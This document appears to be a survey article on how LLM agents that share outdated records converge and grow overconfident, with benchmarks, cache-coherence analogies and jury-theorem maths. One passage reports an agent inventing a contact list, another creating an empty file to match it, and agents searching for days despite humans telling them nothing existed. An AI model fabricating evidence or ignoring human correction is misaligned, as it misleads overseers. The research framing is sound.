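# Confidence inflation and groupthink among AI agents that share outdated information

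## What it means for agents to agree on an outdated record

Agents built on large language models often work from shared records, such as a memory store, a project document, a message board or a one-line status note. When a record goes out of date, every agent that reads it can repeat the same obsolete claim, take the others' agreement as confirmation and grow more confident in it, although no one has rechecked the facts. Each agent may be reasoning sensibly from the information it has, but the group is still wrong and more confident than any member had reason to be.

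Suppose an engineer checks the nightly backup job on Monday, finds that it works, and writes "backup job working" in a status note in the project folder. On Tuesday the job breaks, and nobody changes the note. On Wednesday five agents prepare a software release. They need a working backup because without one, a botched release could permanently destroy customer data. Each agent reads the note, posts to the team's message board that the backup is fine, and then sees four other posts that say the same. After reading the note alone, an agent might have put the chance of a working backup at 80%, but after reading the board it puts the chance at 95%, and the release goes ahead.

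The board now holds five endorsements, which are statements by agents that a claim in the record is correct. All five rest on a single observation from two days ago. They add no further evidence, because an agent that copies Monday's note would have posted the same thing whether or not the job had broken since.

### Agents, shared state and confidence

In this literature, an agent is a language model that acts over several steps. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the model plans, acts through whatever tools it has, observes the outcome, and repeats. A chatbot that answers one question and stops has no such loop, and the paper does not count it as an agent.

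Shared state is any record that more than one agent reads. Two agents that never exchange a message still affect each other if both use the same folder, so Reid and colleagues treat a common file system as a link between agents, just like a direct message. When they consulted companies in mid-2026, they found few that had deliberately connected agents into teams, but assistants working for different employees were interacting through shared documents, calendars and codebases. The release example therefore requires only a shared folder, not an elaborate multi-agent system.

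The outdated record can also be something that doesn't look like a "memory", such as a task list, a permission, a credential or an outstanding commitment. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) includes all of these in its survey of the stored information that steers agents from one session to the next.

Shared state also fails in ways that have little to do with age. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) classifies 14.7% of the issues it examined under memory and state management. One type in this category is state inconsistency, where agents do not all see the same version of the shared record. The five release agents have the opposite problem, since their copies match but are all two days out of date.

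Confidence can mean the probability an agent attaches to its answer. Researchers can ask the agent for a number, or they can compute one from the probabilities the model assigns to its possible next words, as *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) does. Confidence can also mean how sure a reader becomes after seeing how many agents agree. A release manager who sees all five agents in favour may feel nearly certain, even if each agent's own confidence stayed at 80%. Language models can also be influenced by how many agents agree. In *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (2026), the model that made the group's decision gave extra weight to facts tagged as having been stated by many agents.

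An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are correct. Expected calibration error, a common summary measure, groups answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by its number of answers. *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* (2026) applied this measure, with ten bins, to agents that had not yet seen anyone else's opinion. The agents' mean confidence exceeded their accuracy in all four scenarios. The researchers had picked statements likely to provoke disagreement with a medical model, so the gap may be wider than it would be on everyday questions.

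Those agents were overconfident before any group existed, whereas confidence inflation is a rise in confidence without a matching rise in evidence or accuracy. Establishing whether agents that state 95% are right 95% of the time would take many releases. The inflation in the release example can be seen without that count, because nobody observed anything new about the backup job while confidence rose from 80% to 95%.

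### Three steps that can come apart

The failure in the example has three parts: the record is outdated, the agents converge on it, and their confidence rises. Each can occur without the other two, though they often appear together in stories like this one, and fixing one may not fix the others.

Suppose a single agent prepares the release. It reads Monday's note, states 80% confidence and proceeds. The note is outdated, but there is no other agent to agree with it, and its confidence stays at 80%. Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, tested roughly this situation with three recent models. In each of 40 tasks, an agent read a file that then changed, while the old text stayed in the agent's working context. Claude Sonnet 5 answered 20 tasks correctly, GLM 5.2 answered 15 and DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 24. When the file didn't change, all three answered all 40 correctly.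 The researchers designed the tasks so that relying on the old text would probably produce a wrong answer, so the figures measure vulnerability and are a poor guide to how often the problem occurs in ordinary work.

If the backup job had never broken, the note would still be true. Five agents could read it and agree, with each staying at 80% because it accounts for the others having read the same note. This is convergence alone, and it does no harm. Agents can converge even without a record to read. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 30 agents built on the same model that came online at the same moment to write a computer game. Of these, 18 chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop", for their branch of the code.

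Confidence can also rise when there is only one agent and its record is correct. For example, an agent might read the same note three times during a long job and report 80% confidence, then 88%, then 95%, even though rereading the note gave it no new information.

Agents can also converge and grow more confident together when no record is outdated. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* simulated populations of up to 10,000 agents, and with four of the eight models it tested, the population confidently adopted false claims. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied 3,211 failed debates, mostly among open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), on tasks ranging from medical questions to coding. They found premature consensus in 71% of the failed debates and in 20% of a comparison set of successful ones. Because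 agents that agree too soon are sometimes right, early agreement is a warning sign but does not by itself show that they are wrong.

*From Spark to Fire* (2026) formally defines false consensus using a variable that tracks the group's state with respect to one false claim. The variable must exceed a set threshold and stay above it for a set number of consecutive rounds, so a brief shift toward the wrong answer does not count. The definition applies regardless of how the claim came to be false, so it would cover the release agents if their agreement lasted long enough.

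The rise in confidence deserves separate treatment because agents can agree on an outdated record without putting data at risk. Suppose the stale note is back and all five agents repeat it, but each stays at 80% confidence. If the team's rule requires 90% before a release, the agents stop and somebody looks at the job. In the original version, the extra fifteen points put the group above that threshold. Kozobarich, in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, saw something similar as an outside observer of the AI Village, a long-running public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat, documents and a common goal. When several agents there settle on one reading of events, she writes, the convergence "begins to feel like evidence". This is a field observation, not a controlled test, but it describes the move from 80% to 95% rather well.

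### Stale, false, planted and invented claims

A claim is stale if it was true when someone wrote it and is no longer true when someone reads it. Liu and colleagues define this exactly for an observation *o* that an agent made by reading a resource *R*. The observation is stale at a later step *j* if *o* is still in the agent's context and *o* ≠ read<sub>*j*</sub>(*R*), the result the agent would get by reading *R* again at that step. In their example, an agent reads in an online shop's settings file that orders of 100 or more ship free. The threshold then drops to 50, but when asked about an order of 60, the agent answers that it does not qualify.

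Which errors the definition covers depends on what *R* refers to. In the shop, *R* can be the file, because editing the file changes the rule. The agent's copy is out of date, a mismatch that *CoAgent* (2026) calls the "stale-view gap", and reopening the file would fix it. Monday's note is only a report about the backup job. An agent that reopens the note on Wednesday gets the same words, and a test that compares the agent's copy with the note will find nothing wrong. The definition covers this error only if *R* is the backup job itself.

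The wording of a record also affects how long it stays true. "The backup job ran without errors on Monday" will still be true in ten years, but "Backup job working" will eventually stop being true, and readers can't tell from the wording when that happens.

Three other kinds of bad record can look identical to an outdated one. If the engineer had checked the wrong server on Monday, the note would have been an honest mistake, false from the start. If someone who wanted the release to fail had written it, it would be a planted claim. And if nobody had checked anything, and an agent filling in a status form had entered "working" because the field was empty, the model would have invented the claim.

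Much of the experimental work on groups of agents involves planted claims, since experimenters can insert them at will. In *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026), agents that each held part of the evidence had to work out what had happened. Across 360 runs with honest agents, 99 ended without a majority for the truth. With one agent assigned to deceive the others, the number was 309. Only about half of those 309 failures ended in a majority for the wrong answer; in the rest, the group reached no consensus. *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (2026) found nearly all the agents it tested highly vulnerable to collective false memories of verifiable facts. These results are informative about convergence but less directly relevant to outdated records, because an old note can't keep arguing the way a deceiver can.

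Reid and colleagues recount a well-documented case from the AI Village in which agents accepted an invented claim. In mid-2025, an agent running OpenAI's o3 referred to a nonexistent contact list of 93 people. Another agent, asked to look it up, created an empty file with a matching name. Agents that came across the file took it as proof that the list existed, and four of them searched for four days while humans repeatedly told them there was nothing to find.

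The four kinds differ in their history, which an agent can recover only from provenance, the record of where a claim came from, when someone observed it, and who passed it on. Stale notes are harder to detect this way than the other three kinds. Tracing the false note reveals the wrong server, tracing the planted one reveals an author with a motive, and tracing the invented one reveals that there was no observation at all. The stale note leads back to a competent engineer who looked at the right job and wrote down what she saw, so only the date reveals the problem. If anything, a good track record makes matters worse, because it gives readers more reason to rely on her.

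News of a change often doesn't mention the record it makes outdated. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests such cases. For example, a user tells an assistant about cycling to work every day, and months later mentions a broken leg. The second message doesn't contradict the first, but a plan for this week's commute should no longer involve a bicycle. Across 400 such scenarios, the best model evaluated scored 55.2%. The test used single assistants with private conversation histories, and agents with a shared store could do better or worse. It also had no matching set of memories that were wrong from the start, so the claim that outdated information is *harder* to notice than plain falsehood rests on the argument from provenance, not on a measured difference. On the other hand, when a record carries a date, its age is a clue that it may be outdated. Ding and colleagues observe that an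 old memory can override a fresh observation because nothing marks the memory as expired.

### The 2025 risk analysis

In July 2025, the Gradient Institute in Australia, with government support, published an early and fairly full account of this concern for language-model agents. The report, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025), argues that agents that are safe individually may be unsafe as a group, and describes six ways a group controlled by one organisation can fail. Two of the six involve misleading agreement. In monoculture collapse, agents built on the same or similar models make the same mistakes because they share blind spots, even without influencing one another. In conformity bias, one agent makes an error, others accept and repeat it, and the consensus strengthens along the chain even though no agent was very confident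 to begin with. The report also uses "groupthink", Irving Janis's term for poor decisions in human groups whose wish for agreement suppresses criticism, to describe one weakness of loosely organised swarms of agents.

They illustrate monoculture with a hypothetical case of fraud detection. Five variants of one base model each handle one task: monitoring transactions, analysing patterns, scoring risks, checking compliance or generating alerts. Fraudsters find wording that the base model consistently misclassifies, so every agent passes their transactions. Because all five agree, the system reports high confidence that the transactions are legitimate, and the fraud continues until human auditors spot the pattern.

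As in the release example, five votes share one underlying fault, and the confidence figure comes from counting the votes. Here, though, the fault is in the shared note rather than in the models. Replacing the five variants in the release example with five unrelated models might well expose the fraud, though less reliably than one would hope. A study that Reid and colleagues cite in their 2026 follow-up covered more than 350 models and found that when two of them both get a question wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. But five unrelated models given Monday's note would all still read that the backup job works.

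The follow-up describes a failure closer to the release example, which it calls shared-understanding drift. A group's shared records stop matching the facts, even though each agent reasons validly from the information it has. In the follow-up's cases, though, the agents cause the mismatch by treating a fabrication as real or by gradually reinterpreting their task. In the release example, the mismatch arose because the backup job changed on Tuesday while the agents and the note stayed the same.

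## How shared records go out of date and why agents keep using them

Whether a record is stale depends on three times: when someone observed the fact (*t*<sub>obs</sub>), when the fact stopped being true (*t*<sub>end</sub>), and when an agent read the record (*t*<sub>read</sub>). The record is stale if

*t*<sub>obs</sub> < *t*<sub>end</sub> ≤ *t*<sub>read</sub>.

In the release example, the times are Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday. The note would have been current if the agents had read it on Monday evening, and false from the start if the job had already been broken when the engineer looked.

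An agent that reads a dated note knows *t*<sub>obs</sub> and *t*<sub>read</sub> but not *t*<sub>end</sub>. The chance that the note is still true depends on its age and on how quickly facts of that kind change. Suppose backup jobs break at a constant rate, once every twenty days on average, and nobody repairs them. The chance that a job which worked *a* days ago still works is then *e*<sup>−*a*/20</sup>, or about 90% after two days and 22% after thirty. A thirty-day-old note about which city the office is in would be almost as reliable as when it was written. File dates can also mislead, because they usually record when someone saved the note. If the engineer checks a job on Monday and saves the note on Wednesday, the information looks two days newer than it is.

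A stale record can still be relevant and faithful to its source. *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that leaves a travel-planning team with a correct itinerary. While it is away, the team books a different hotel and the railway changes the departure time. The saved itinerary is still relevant to the question "where are we staying?" and still matches what was true when the agent saved it. In the paper's notation, Rel(*m*, *q*) = 1 but Adm(*m*) = 0, which means memory *m* is relevant to query *q* but inadmissible as a basis for action. A search tool that ranks memories by relevance will still return the old itinerary.

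### Routes to a stale read

The record of the backup job goes out of date in the simplest way, because the job changes and nobody writes down the change. Nothing in the project folder changes on Tuesday, so a program that watches the folder for edits detects nothing. An agent can discover the change only by checking the job itself.

Another agent can also cause the change. *CoAgent* includes a case measured on a live cluster running Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many machines. One agent had to find and repair services that were running a faulty version. The other had to copy whatever version one service was running into a "canary", a trial copy of the service that would later take a small share of live traffic. The repair agent listed the services before the canary existed. At 4.5 seconds the other agent read the service's version, which was still faulty, and at 6.1 seconds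 it created the canary. At 8.2 seconds the repair agent fixed the service. Both agents reported success, but the canary kept the faulty version.

If the agents had worked one after the other, in either order, the canary would have ended up with the right version. Neither agent made a reasoning error. The version the canary agent read went out of date in under four seconds, so a read can be stale even when the note is recent. The agents were already writing to separate objects, so telling them to do that wouldn't have helped.

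An agent can also hold an old copy even when the shared record is up to date. Everything a model has read during a session stays in its context, the text it receives at each step. Agent software usually only adds to this text, partly because leaving the earlier part unchanged lets the model reuse computation. If a colleague corrects the status note after an agent has opened it, the old version remains in the agent's context, and the agent will keep reasoning from it until it rereads the note or something alerts it to the change.

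Lastly, copies of a note can stay wrong after someone corrects the original. Suppose someone changes the note to "backup job broken" on Wednesday morning. By then one agent may have written a release plan with the line "backups covered", and another may have copied that line into a handover summary. Nobody thinks to update either document, because neither mentions the status note. The summary may also have left out the original date and any doubts, which makes its source harder to trace.

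### The comparison with computer caches

Computer engineers have dealt with outdated copies for decades. Each core of a processor keeps copies of frequently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache, and when one core changes a value, the other cores' copies become outdated. *Token Coherence* (2026) takes its definition of cache coherence from a textbook by Sorin, Hill and Wood: every read of a memory location must return the most recent write, and writes to the same location must happen in a single order. The MESI protocol achieves this by giving each cached copy one of four states:

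- Modified: this cache holds the only valid copy, and main memory is stale.
- Exclusive: only this cache holds the value, and it matches main memory.
- Shared: other caches may hold the same valid value.
- Invalid: the core must fetch the value again before using it.

When a core writes a value, the protocol marks the copies in other cores' caches invalid. In the version for agents, each agent's working copy of a document acts as a cache, the shared store acts as main memory, and a messaging system notifies agents when their copies become invalid.

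A related notion, memory consistency, covers the order in which one processor's writes become visible to the others. In *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective*, Yu, Ni and colleagues (2026) divide it into two problems for agents: when and in what order other agents see a write, and what an agent should do when it finds conflicting versions. They expect both to be harder than in hardware because a plan may depend on evidence without anyone having declared the link. They also wrote that nobody had formally defined consistency for agents. The survey by Ding and colleagues has since reported a machine-checked hierarchy of consistency levels, with names for the errors that occur when agents write at the same time.

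The comparison is imperfect because hardware prevents a core from using an invalid copy, but no such rule applies to text in a language model's context. An old sentence can keep influencing the model's answers after a newer sentence has contradicted it.

Liu and colleagues gave a single agent a file containing an altered sentence, then restored the original wording once the agent had read it. They compared several ways of dealing with the outdated text. One alerted the agent that the file had changed. A stricter method made the agent view the old and new wording before it could answer. Their own system, Concord, edited the agent's context directly, either by replacing the outdated text or by removing it and requiring the agent to read the file again. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 40.

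| Model | No signal | Alert | Old and new wording shown | Concord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 26 | 36 | 40 |
| GLM 5.2 | 15 | 23 | 31 | 40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 | 31 | 38 | 40 |

The alert helped mainly when it led the agent to look again. GLM 5.2 answered correctly in 17 of the 18 tasks where it reread a file after the alert, and in only 6 of the other 22. The agent chose when to reread, so easier tasks may account for part of that gap. Still, telling an agent that a file has changed is clearly not enough. Showing both wordings worked better but used many tokens (the word fragments that models process). Concord used 46.4% fewer across the three models.

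The content of the warning may matter too. In *CoAgent*, a notice identifies the object that changed and includes its new value, and the agent decides what to repair. The outcome was correct in 95 of 100 trials, and in the other five the agent misjudged whether the notice was relevant. This result is not directly comparable with that of Liu and colleagues because the tasks and the model differed. But an agent that receives the new value at least doesn't have to decide to fetch it.

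Concord's perfect score shows that software can invalidate text in a context if it knows which file the text came from. The prototype detected only changes made through one editing tool, and it did not invalidate summaries, plans or decisions that the agent had already derived from the old text. Cache protocols don't face this second problem because they don't have to determine what a value implies.

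Another, more basic difference is that main memory is the source of truth for a cache, while Monday's note is only a report about the backup job. The release agents would therefore not have been helped by keeping their copies perfectly in sync with the shared folder.

### The STALE benchmark

The broken-leg example comes from STALE, whose 400 scenarios cover more than 100 everyday topics. Chao and colleagues left out phrases like "I no longer" so that the model would have to infer each change.

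In half of the scenarios, both statements concern the same fact. For example, a user whose home was in Seattle later talks about arranging utilities for a flat in Portland. In the other half, a change in one fact affects another, as when a broken leg rules out cycling to work. Some of these require a large inference. In one, a user who is used to the pace of life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot, driven indoors by dry heat. The assistant should conclude that the user has moved, though the user could plausibly be on holiday.

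Language models wrote the scenarios, and human experts reviewed and edited them. The researchers then placed the two relevant conversations in a long history, up to 150,000 tokens, among unrelated conversations. They asked three separate questions about each scenario, 1,200 in all:

- *State resolution* (SR) asks directly whether the old fact still holds: "does the user still commute by cycling?"
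- *Premise resistance* (PR) takes the old fact for granted, for example by requesting a bicycle maintenance plan because the user rides every day. A correct answer rejects the premise.
- *Implicit policy adaptation* (IPA) mentions neither fact. The user asks for this week's commute plan, and a correct answer takes the injury into account.

Another language model graded the answers, and its grades matched those of human graders 95.8% of the time. The table shows scores in percent. "Same" means conflicts about a single fact, and "knock-on" means conflicts where a change to one fact undermines another. The last six rows are memory systems, all running on GPT-4o-mini.

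| System | SR: same | SR: knock-on | PR: same | PR: knock-on | IPA: same | IPA: knock-on | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0 | 69.0 | 30.0 | 14.0 | 71.0 | 55.0 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.0 | 42.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 39.0 | 23.0 | 31.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41.0 | 25.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 42.0 | 23.5 | 22.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.0 | 9.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 29.0 | 17.0 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 36.0 | 21.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 21.5 | 7.5 | 14.6 |
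| GPT-5.4 nano | 20.5 | 9.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 21.5 | 6.5 | 9.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30.0 | 9.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.0 | 1.5 | 8.7 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10.5 | 5.5 | 1.5 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.5 | 6.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 2.6 |
| CUPMEM | 91.0 | 89.0 | 78.0 | 75.0 | 32.0 | 43.0 | 68.0 |
| LightMem | 52.5 | 21.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 23.5 | 7.5 | 17.8 |
| mem-0 | 17.0 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 22.0 | 6.5 | 8.3 |
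| LiCoMemory | 15.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 22.5 | 4.0 | 7.6 |
| Zep | 10.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 19.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| A-mem | 13.5 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.5 | 1.5 | 5.1 |

Models that recognised a memory was outdated did not always act on the update. When the old and new statements concerned the same fact, Qwen3.5-27B recognised the change 76% of the time but took it into account in only 39% of its plans. The result was occasionally reversed. LiCoMemory, for example, did better on plans than on direct questions.

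Questions that presupposed the old fact lowered scores the most. On the same scenarios, Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 92% to 30% and Qwen3.5-27B from 76% to 4%. Instructions in shared work are also full of presuppositions. An agent told "Now that backups are working, prepare the release" may do so even if it would have correctly answered a direct question about the backup job.

Knock-on changes were harder for nearly every system. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 23 points on direct questions and 16 on each of the other two kinds.

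The researchers also examined LightMem, the best of the existing memory systems, to find where its updates failed. It retrieved the new information for 77.5% of the direct questions but ranked the old information first for 88.2% of them. For questions with a false premise, it failed 99% of the time even when it had retrieved the new information. The problem began when the system stored that information. The relevant old memory was among its top three matches in 60.5% of cases, but it marked only 3.3% of those old memories as needing an update, so both versions stayed in the store with nothing to show which was current.

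CUPMEM, the researchers' prototype, makes that decision when new information arrives. A language model compares the information with existing memories and decides whether to keep each one, mark it stale, replace it, or mark the current value as unknown. It also checks memories in related areas, such as exercise and commuting after news of an injury. When a question comes in, CUPMEM answers from the memories still marked active and blocks premises that rest on stale ones. This raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%.

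Most of that gain came from direct questions and false premises. CUPMEM scored only 32% and 43% on planning, below Gemini 3.1 Pro without any memory system. *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (2026) traces these planning failures to the point where the model writes its answer, after the memory has been updated correctly. A stronger model may help. When Xiong and colleagues ran CUPMEM with the larger Qwen3.5-122B on a subset of the knock-on scenarios, it scored 75% on planning and 80.6% overall. It also used about two million tokens per scenario, roughly nine times as many as the methods that used the fewest.

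CUPMEM also relies on a fixed list of the kinds of facts about a user's life, which would need rebuilding for, say, a software project. Each STALE scenario has only one change, whereas a shared project record may go through dozens.

### When old and new versions sit side by side

When a store keeps every version of a fact, the retriever may pass the model an outdated one. Ranking by similarity doesn't reliably prevent this, because "The backup job works" and "The backup job is broken" are about equally similar to a question about the backup job. In *StaleBench* (2026), a retriever that ranked statements by similarity returned the outdated version 53% of the time.

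Retrieving both the old and new versions of a record doesn't solve the problem either. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave models four numbered statements and told them that higher numbers replaced lower ones. When the correct statement came with three unrelated ones, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B both answered all 74 questions correctly. When the researchers swapped one of the unrelated statements for an obsolete version of the correct one, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B. All 50 errors gave the obsolete answer.

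The design isolates the effect because the length, the instructions and the correct statement stayed the same. But the "new" facts were invented and the "old" ones were often true. For instance, the models had to accept that Thomas Kyd wrote *The Marriage of Figaro* and ignore an older statement that correctly named Beaumarchais. Some of the errors may therefore reflect what the models learned in training rather than a general tendency to follow outdated text. An outdated status note about a backup job would not have that support from training.

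Giving Qwen2.5-7B about 34 retrieved statements instead of four lowered its accuracy on a 100-question set from 45% to 32%, even though the newest statement was included every time.

Dates help a model choose, as long as they are right. In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) tested four small Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Unsurprisingly, the models followed a stale note 92% to 100% of the time when they had nothing else to go on. The release agents also have only a stale note until one of them checks the job.

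Another test put the note next to a current entry from an authoritative source, such as a calendar showing that a meeting was in Room B when the note said Room A. The 8-billion-parameter model never followed a plain stale note, but when the researchers made the note look more current, it did so up to 100% of the time, compared with 63% for the smallest model. Dating the note one day after the calendar entry was enough to cause the increase, and later dates added little. The larger models read the dates correctly and relied on them. So if an agent re-saves Monday's note on Wednesday and the file gets a new date, a better model could be more likely to follow it. However, the models tested are much smaller than those behind most working agents, and the calendar entry was text in a prompt, not the result of a live check.

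### Tests with several agents, and reports from real projects

STALE, Concord, the obsolete-fact experiment and the tests of dated notes all gave a single model an old record. They show how one model handles stale information, which is the first step in the release example, but none of them let agents see one another's conclusions.

*CoAgent* tested two agents running at the same time. The researchers built ten pairs of office and cluster-management tasks in which one agent's work could disrupt the other's, and ran each pair ten times. Without coordination, only 13% of runs ended in a state that the agents could have reached by working one after the other. Because the pairs were designed to clash, this figure indicates how badly uncoordinated agents can do and doesn't measure how often they fail in ordinary use.

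In a test by Xiong and colleagues, one of five agents left, the other four changed the shared state, and the first returned with its old memory. When the changes explicitly replaced old entries, an ordinary memory store did about as well as any other method. This was not true for knock-on changes taken from STALE, where the best comparison method scored 30.0% with Qwen3.5-122B, 26.9% with DeepSeek V4 Flash and 70.3% with Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers' own method, TRACE, checks each old memory against what happened during the agent's absence before letting the agent use it, and scored 52.3%, 54.4% and 88.8% with the same models.

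Wiping the returning agent's memory worked well in one part of the study, where the current shared state contained what the agent needed. But it scored between 9% and 16% on the knock-on scenarios, because the agent lost valid information along with the outdated information. Neither multi-agent study measured whether agents grew more confident by agreeing with one another.

*Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* offers evidence from everyday use. The researchers collected 22,848 closed issues from 21 projects and used a language model, then manual review, to select 944 about multi-agent behaviour. Memory and state problems were the second most common category at 14.7%, behind problems with coordinating and executing tasks at 22.0%. Of the memory and state issues, 42 involved agents losing shared context and 36 involved inconsistent state.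 In one report, a second agent often couldn't see what the previous agent had stored.

These are shares of reported problems, so they don't measure how often a shared record is stale when an agent reads it. They probably also miss many of the failures that matter most here. People file an issue when something visibly breaks, but in the canary case both agents reported success.

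## How much evidence agreement adds when agents share a source

An agent that uses Monday's note to decide about the release needs to know what the engineer wrote and whether it is still true on Wednesday. Having four other agents read the note helps establish what she wrote, because they would probably catch the mistake if the first agent skipped a line or mixed up two jobs. But it adds no evidence about whether what she wrote is still true.

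### The release example in numbers

Suppose a release manager thinks, before reading anything, that the backup has a 50% chance of working, and that a note like Monday's would raise her estimate to 70%. In the odds form of Bayes' rule, she multiplies her starting odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the backup works than if it doesn't. A 50% chance is odds of 1 to 1 and a 70% chance is odds of 7 to 3, so the note has a likelihood ratio of 7/3.

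She hasn't seen the note, but she finds five agents on the message board posting that the backup is fine. If they are only repeating the note, the first post gives her the same evidence as the note itself and brings her estimate to 70%. The other four would have appeared whether or not the job had broken, so each has a likelihood ratio of 1, and her estimate would stay at 70% even if there were five hundred posts.

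If she takes the posts for five separate checks of the job, each as informative as the note, she multiplies by 7/3 five times:

(7/3)<sup>5</sup> ≈ 69.

Odds of 69 to 1 are a probability of 98.6%, so her estimate of the risk that there is no backup has fallen from 30% to 1.4%, even though nobody has checked the job since Monday. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) and other studies test whether language models make the same mistake.

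The manager can't tell from the posts alone which calculation is right. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, considers two agreeing reports that are each right 70% of the time. (In computer security, a Sybil attack is when one participant poses as many.) If one report copies the other, the probability that they are right stays at 70%, and if they are independent it rises to 84.5%. Bara proves that no rule that uses only the reports and their accuracy can give the right probability in both cases. The best compromise is about 77%, which is off by about 7 points in either case.

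The wording of the reports is also a poor guide to how many separate sources they draw on. Bara tested a program that counted sources by grouping reports with similar written reasoning. Changing only the style of the text changed the average count by 1.4 groups, while going from one real source to four changed it by 0.04.

Real readers make mistakes, so a second reading of the same note usually adds some evidence. Suppose each agent misreads the note 10% of the time, independently of the others. The manager's confidence in Wednesday is then 66% after one post, 69.5% after two matching posts, and 70.0% after five. The extra posts remove her doubt about the note's wording, but they don't reduce the 30% chance that the note is wrong about Wednesday.

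### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, gives a mathematical reason to trust a large group that agrees. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) states it in modern form. Suppose an odd number of people vote independently between two options, and each has the same probability *p* of being right. If *p* is above one half, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, with a probability that approaches 1. When *p* is 70%, the majority is right 83.7% of the time with five voters and 90.1% with nine.

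These figures are averages over every way the vote could split, which is why 83.7% is so far below the 98.6% in the release example. A manager looking at a finished vote should use the split she sees. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the formula for independent voters. If the winning side leads by *d* votes, it is right with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)<sup>*d*</sup>).

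With *p* at 70%, a majority of fourteen advisers is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when they split 8 to 6. Two advisers who agree are right equally often, because the lead is two votes in both cases. Five advisers who all agree have a lead of five and are right 98.6% of the time.

Independence here means that, once the true state is fixed, learning that one voter is wrong does not make it more likely that another is wrong. The release agents violate this as badly as possible, because all five are wrong on every day when the note is out of date.

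In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004), jurors' votes depend on the facts only through a shared body of evidence. As the jury grows, the accuracy of the majority approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading, which is usually below 1. In the release example, that limit is 70%. *Jury theorems* goes further and rejects, for almost all real applications, the claim that very large groups are infallible.

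### The effective number of independent votes

Most groups of five agents fall somewhere between five copies of one agent and five independent checks. The usual way to place a group on that scale is to measure how much its agents' votes vary together.

Let *X<sub>i</sub>* be 1 if agent *i* is right and 0 if it is wrong. If every agent is right with probability *p*, each *X<sub>i</sub>* has variance *p*(1 − *p*). Let *ρ* be the average correlation between pairs of agents. The variance of the number of correct votes, *S*, is the sum of the *n* individual variances plus a covariance of *ρp*(1 − *p*) for each of the *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs:

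Var(*S*) = *np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*].

Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the share of correct votes:

Var(*S*/*n*) = *p*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*] / *n*.

A group of *m* independent agents would have a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*m*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the effective number of independent votes:

*n*<sub>eff</sub> = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

The effective number of agents, *n*<sub>eff</sub>, falls from *n* with no correlation to 1 with perfect correlation. In general, 1/*n*<sub>eff</sub> equals *ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*, where *ρ* is the correlation. Adding agents shrinks only the last term, so *n*<sub>eff</sub> can never exceed 1/*ρ*. *Odds Law* (2026) points out that at a correlation of 0.1, a committee of a thousand is worth about ten independent voters.

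The formula assumes that all the agents are equally accurate and that every pair is about equally correlated. It also matches only the spread of the group's vote share. *SCAFFOLD* (2026) therefore calls it illustrative and does not use it to estimate confidence. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) derives a majority's accuracy from it, but only by assuming that the number of correct votes follows a bell curve.

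Two groups with the same average accuracy and the same correlation between votes can have majorities that differ widely in accuracy. Suppose agents in one group are right 60% of the time on half of all questions and 80% of the time on the rest. Agents in the other group are right 40% of the time on a tenth of questions and 73.3% of the time on the rest. Within each question, the votes are independent. Both groups average 70%, and both have a correlation of about 0.048, so neither can be worth more than 21 independent votes. If the groups are large enough, the first group's majority is almost always right, while the second's is wrong on about a tenth of all questions. *Odds Law* proves that as a committee grows, its majority's error rate approaches the share of questions on which a shared factor pushes the members' accuracy below 50%.

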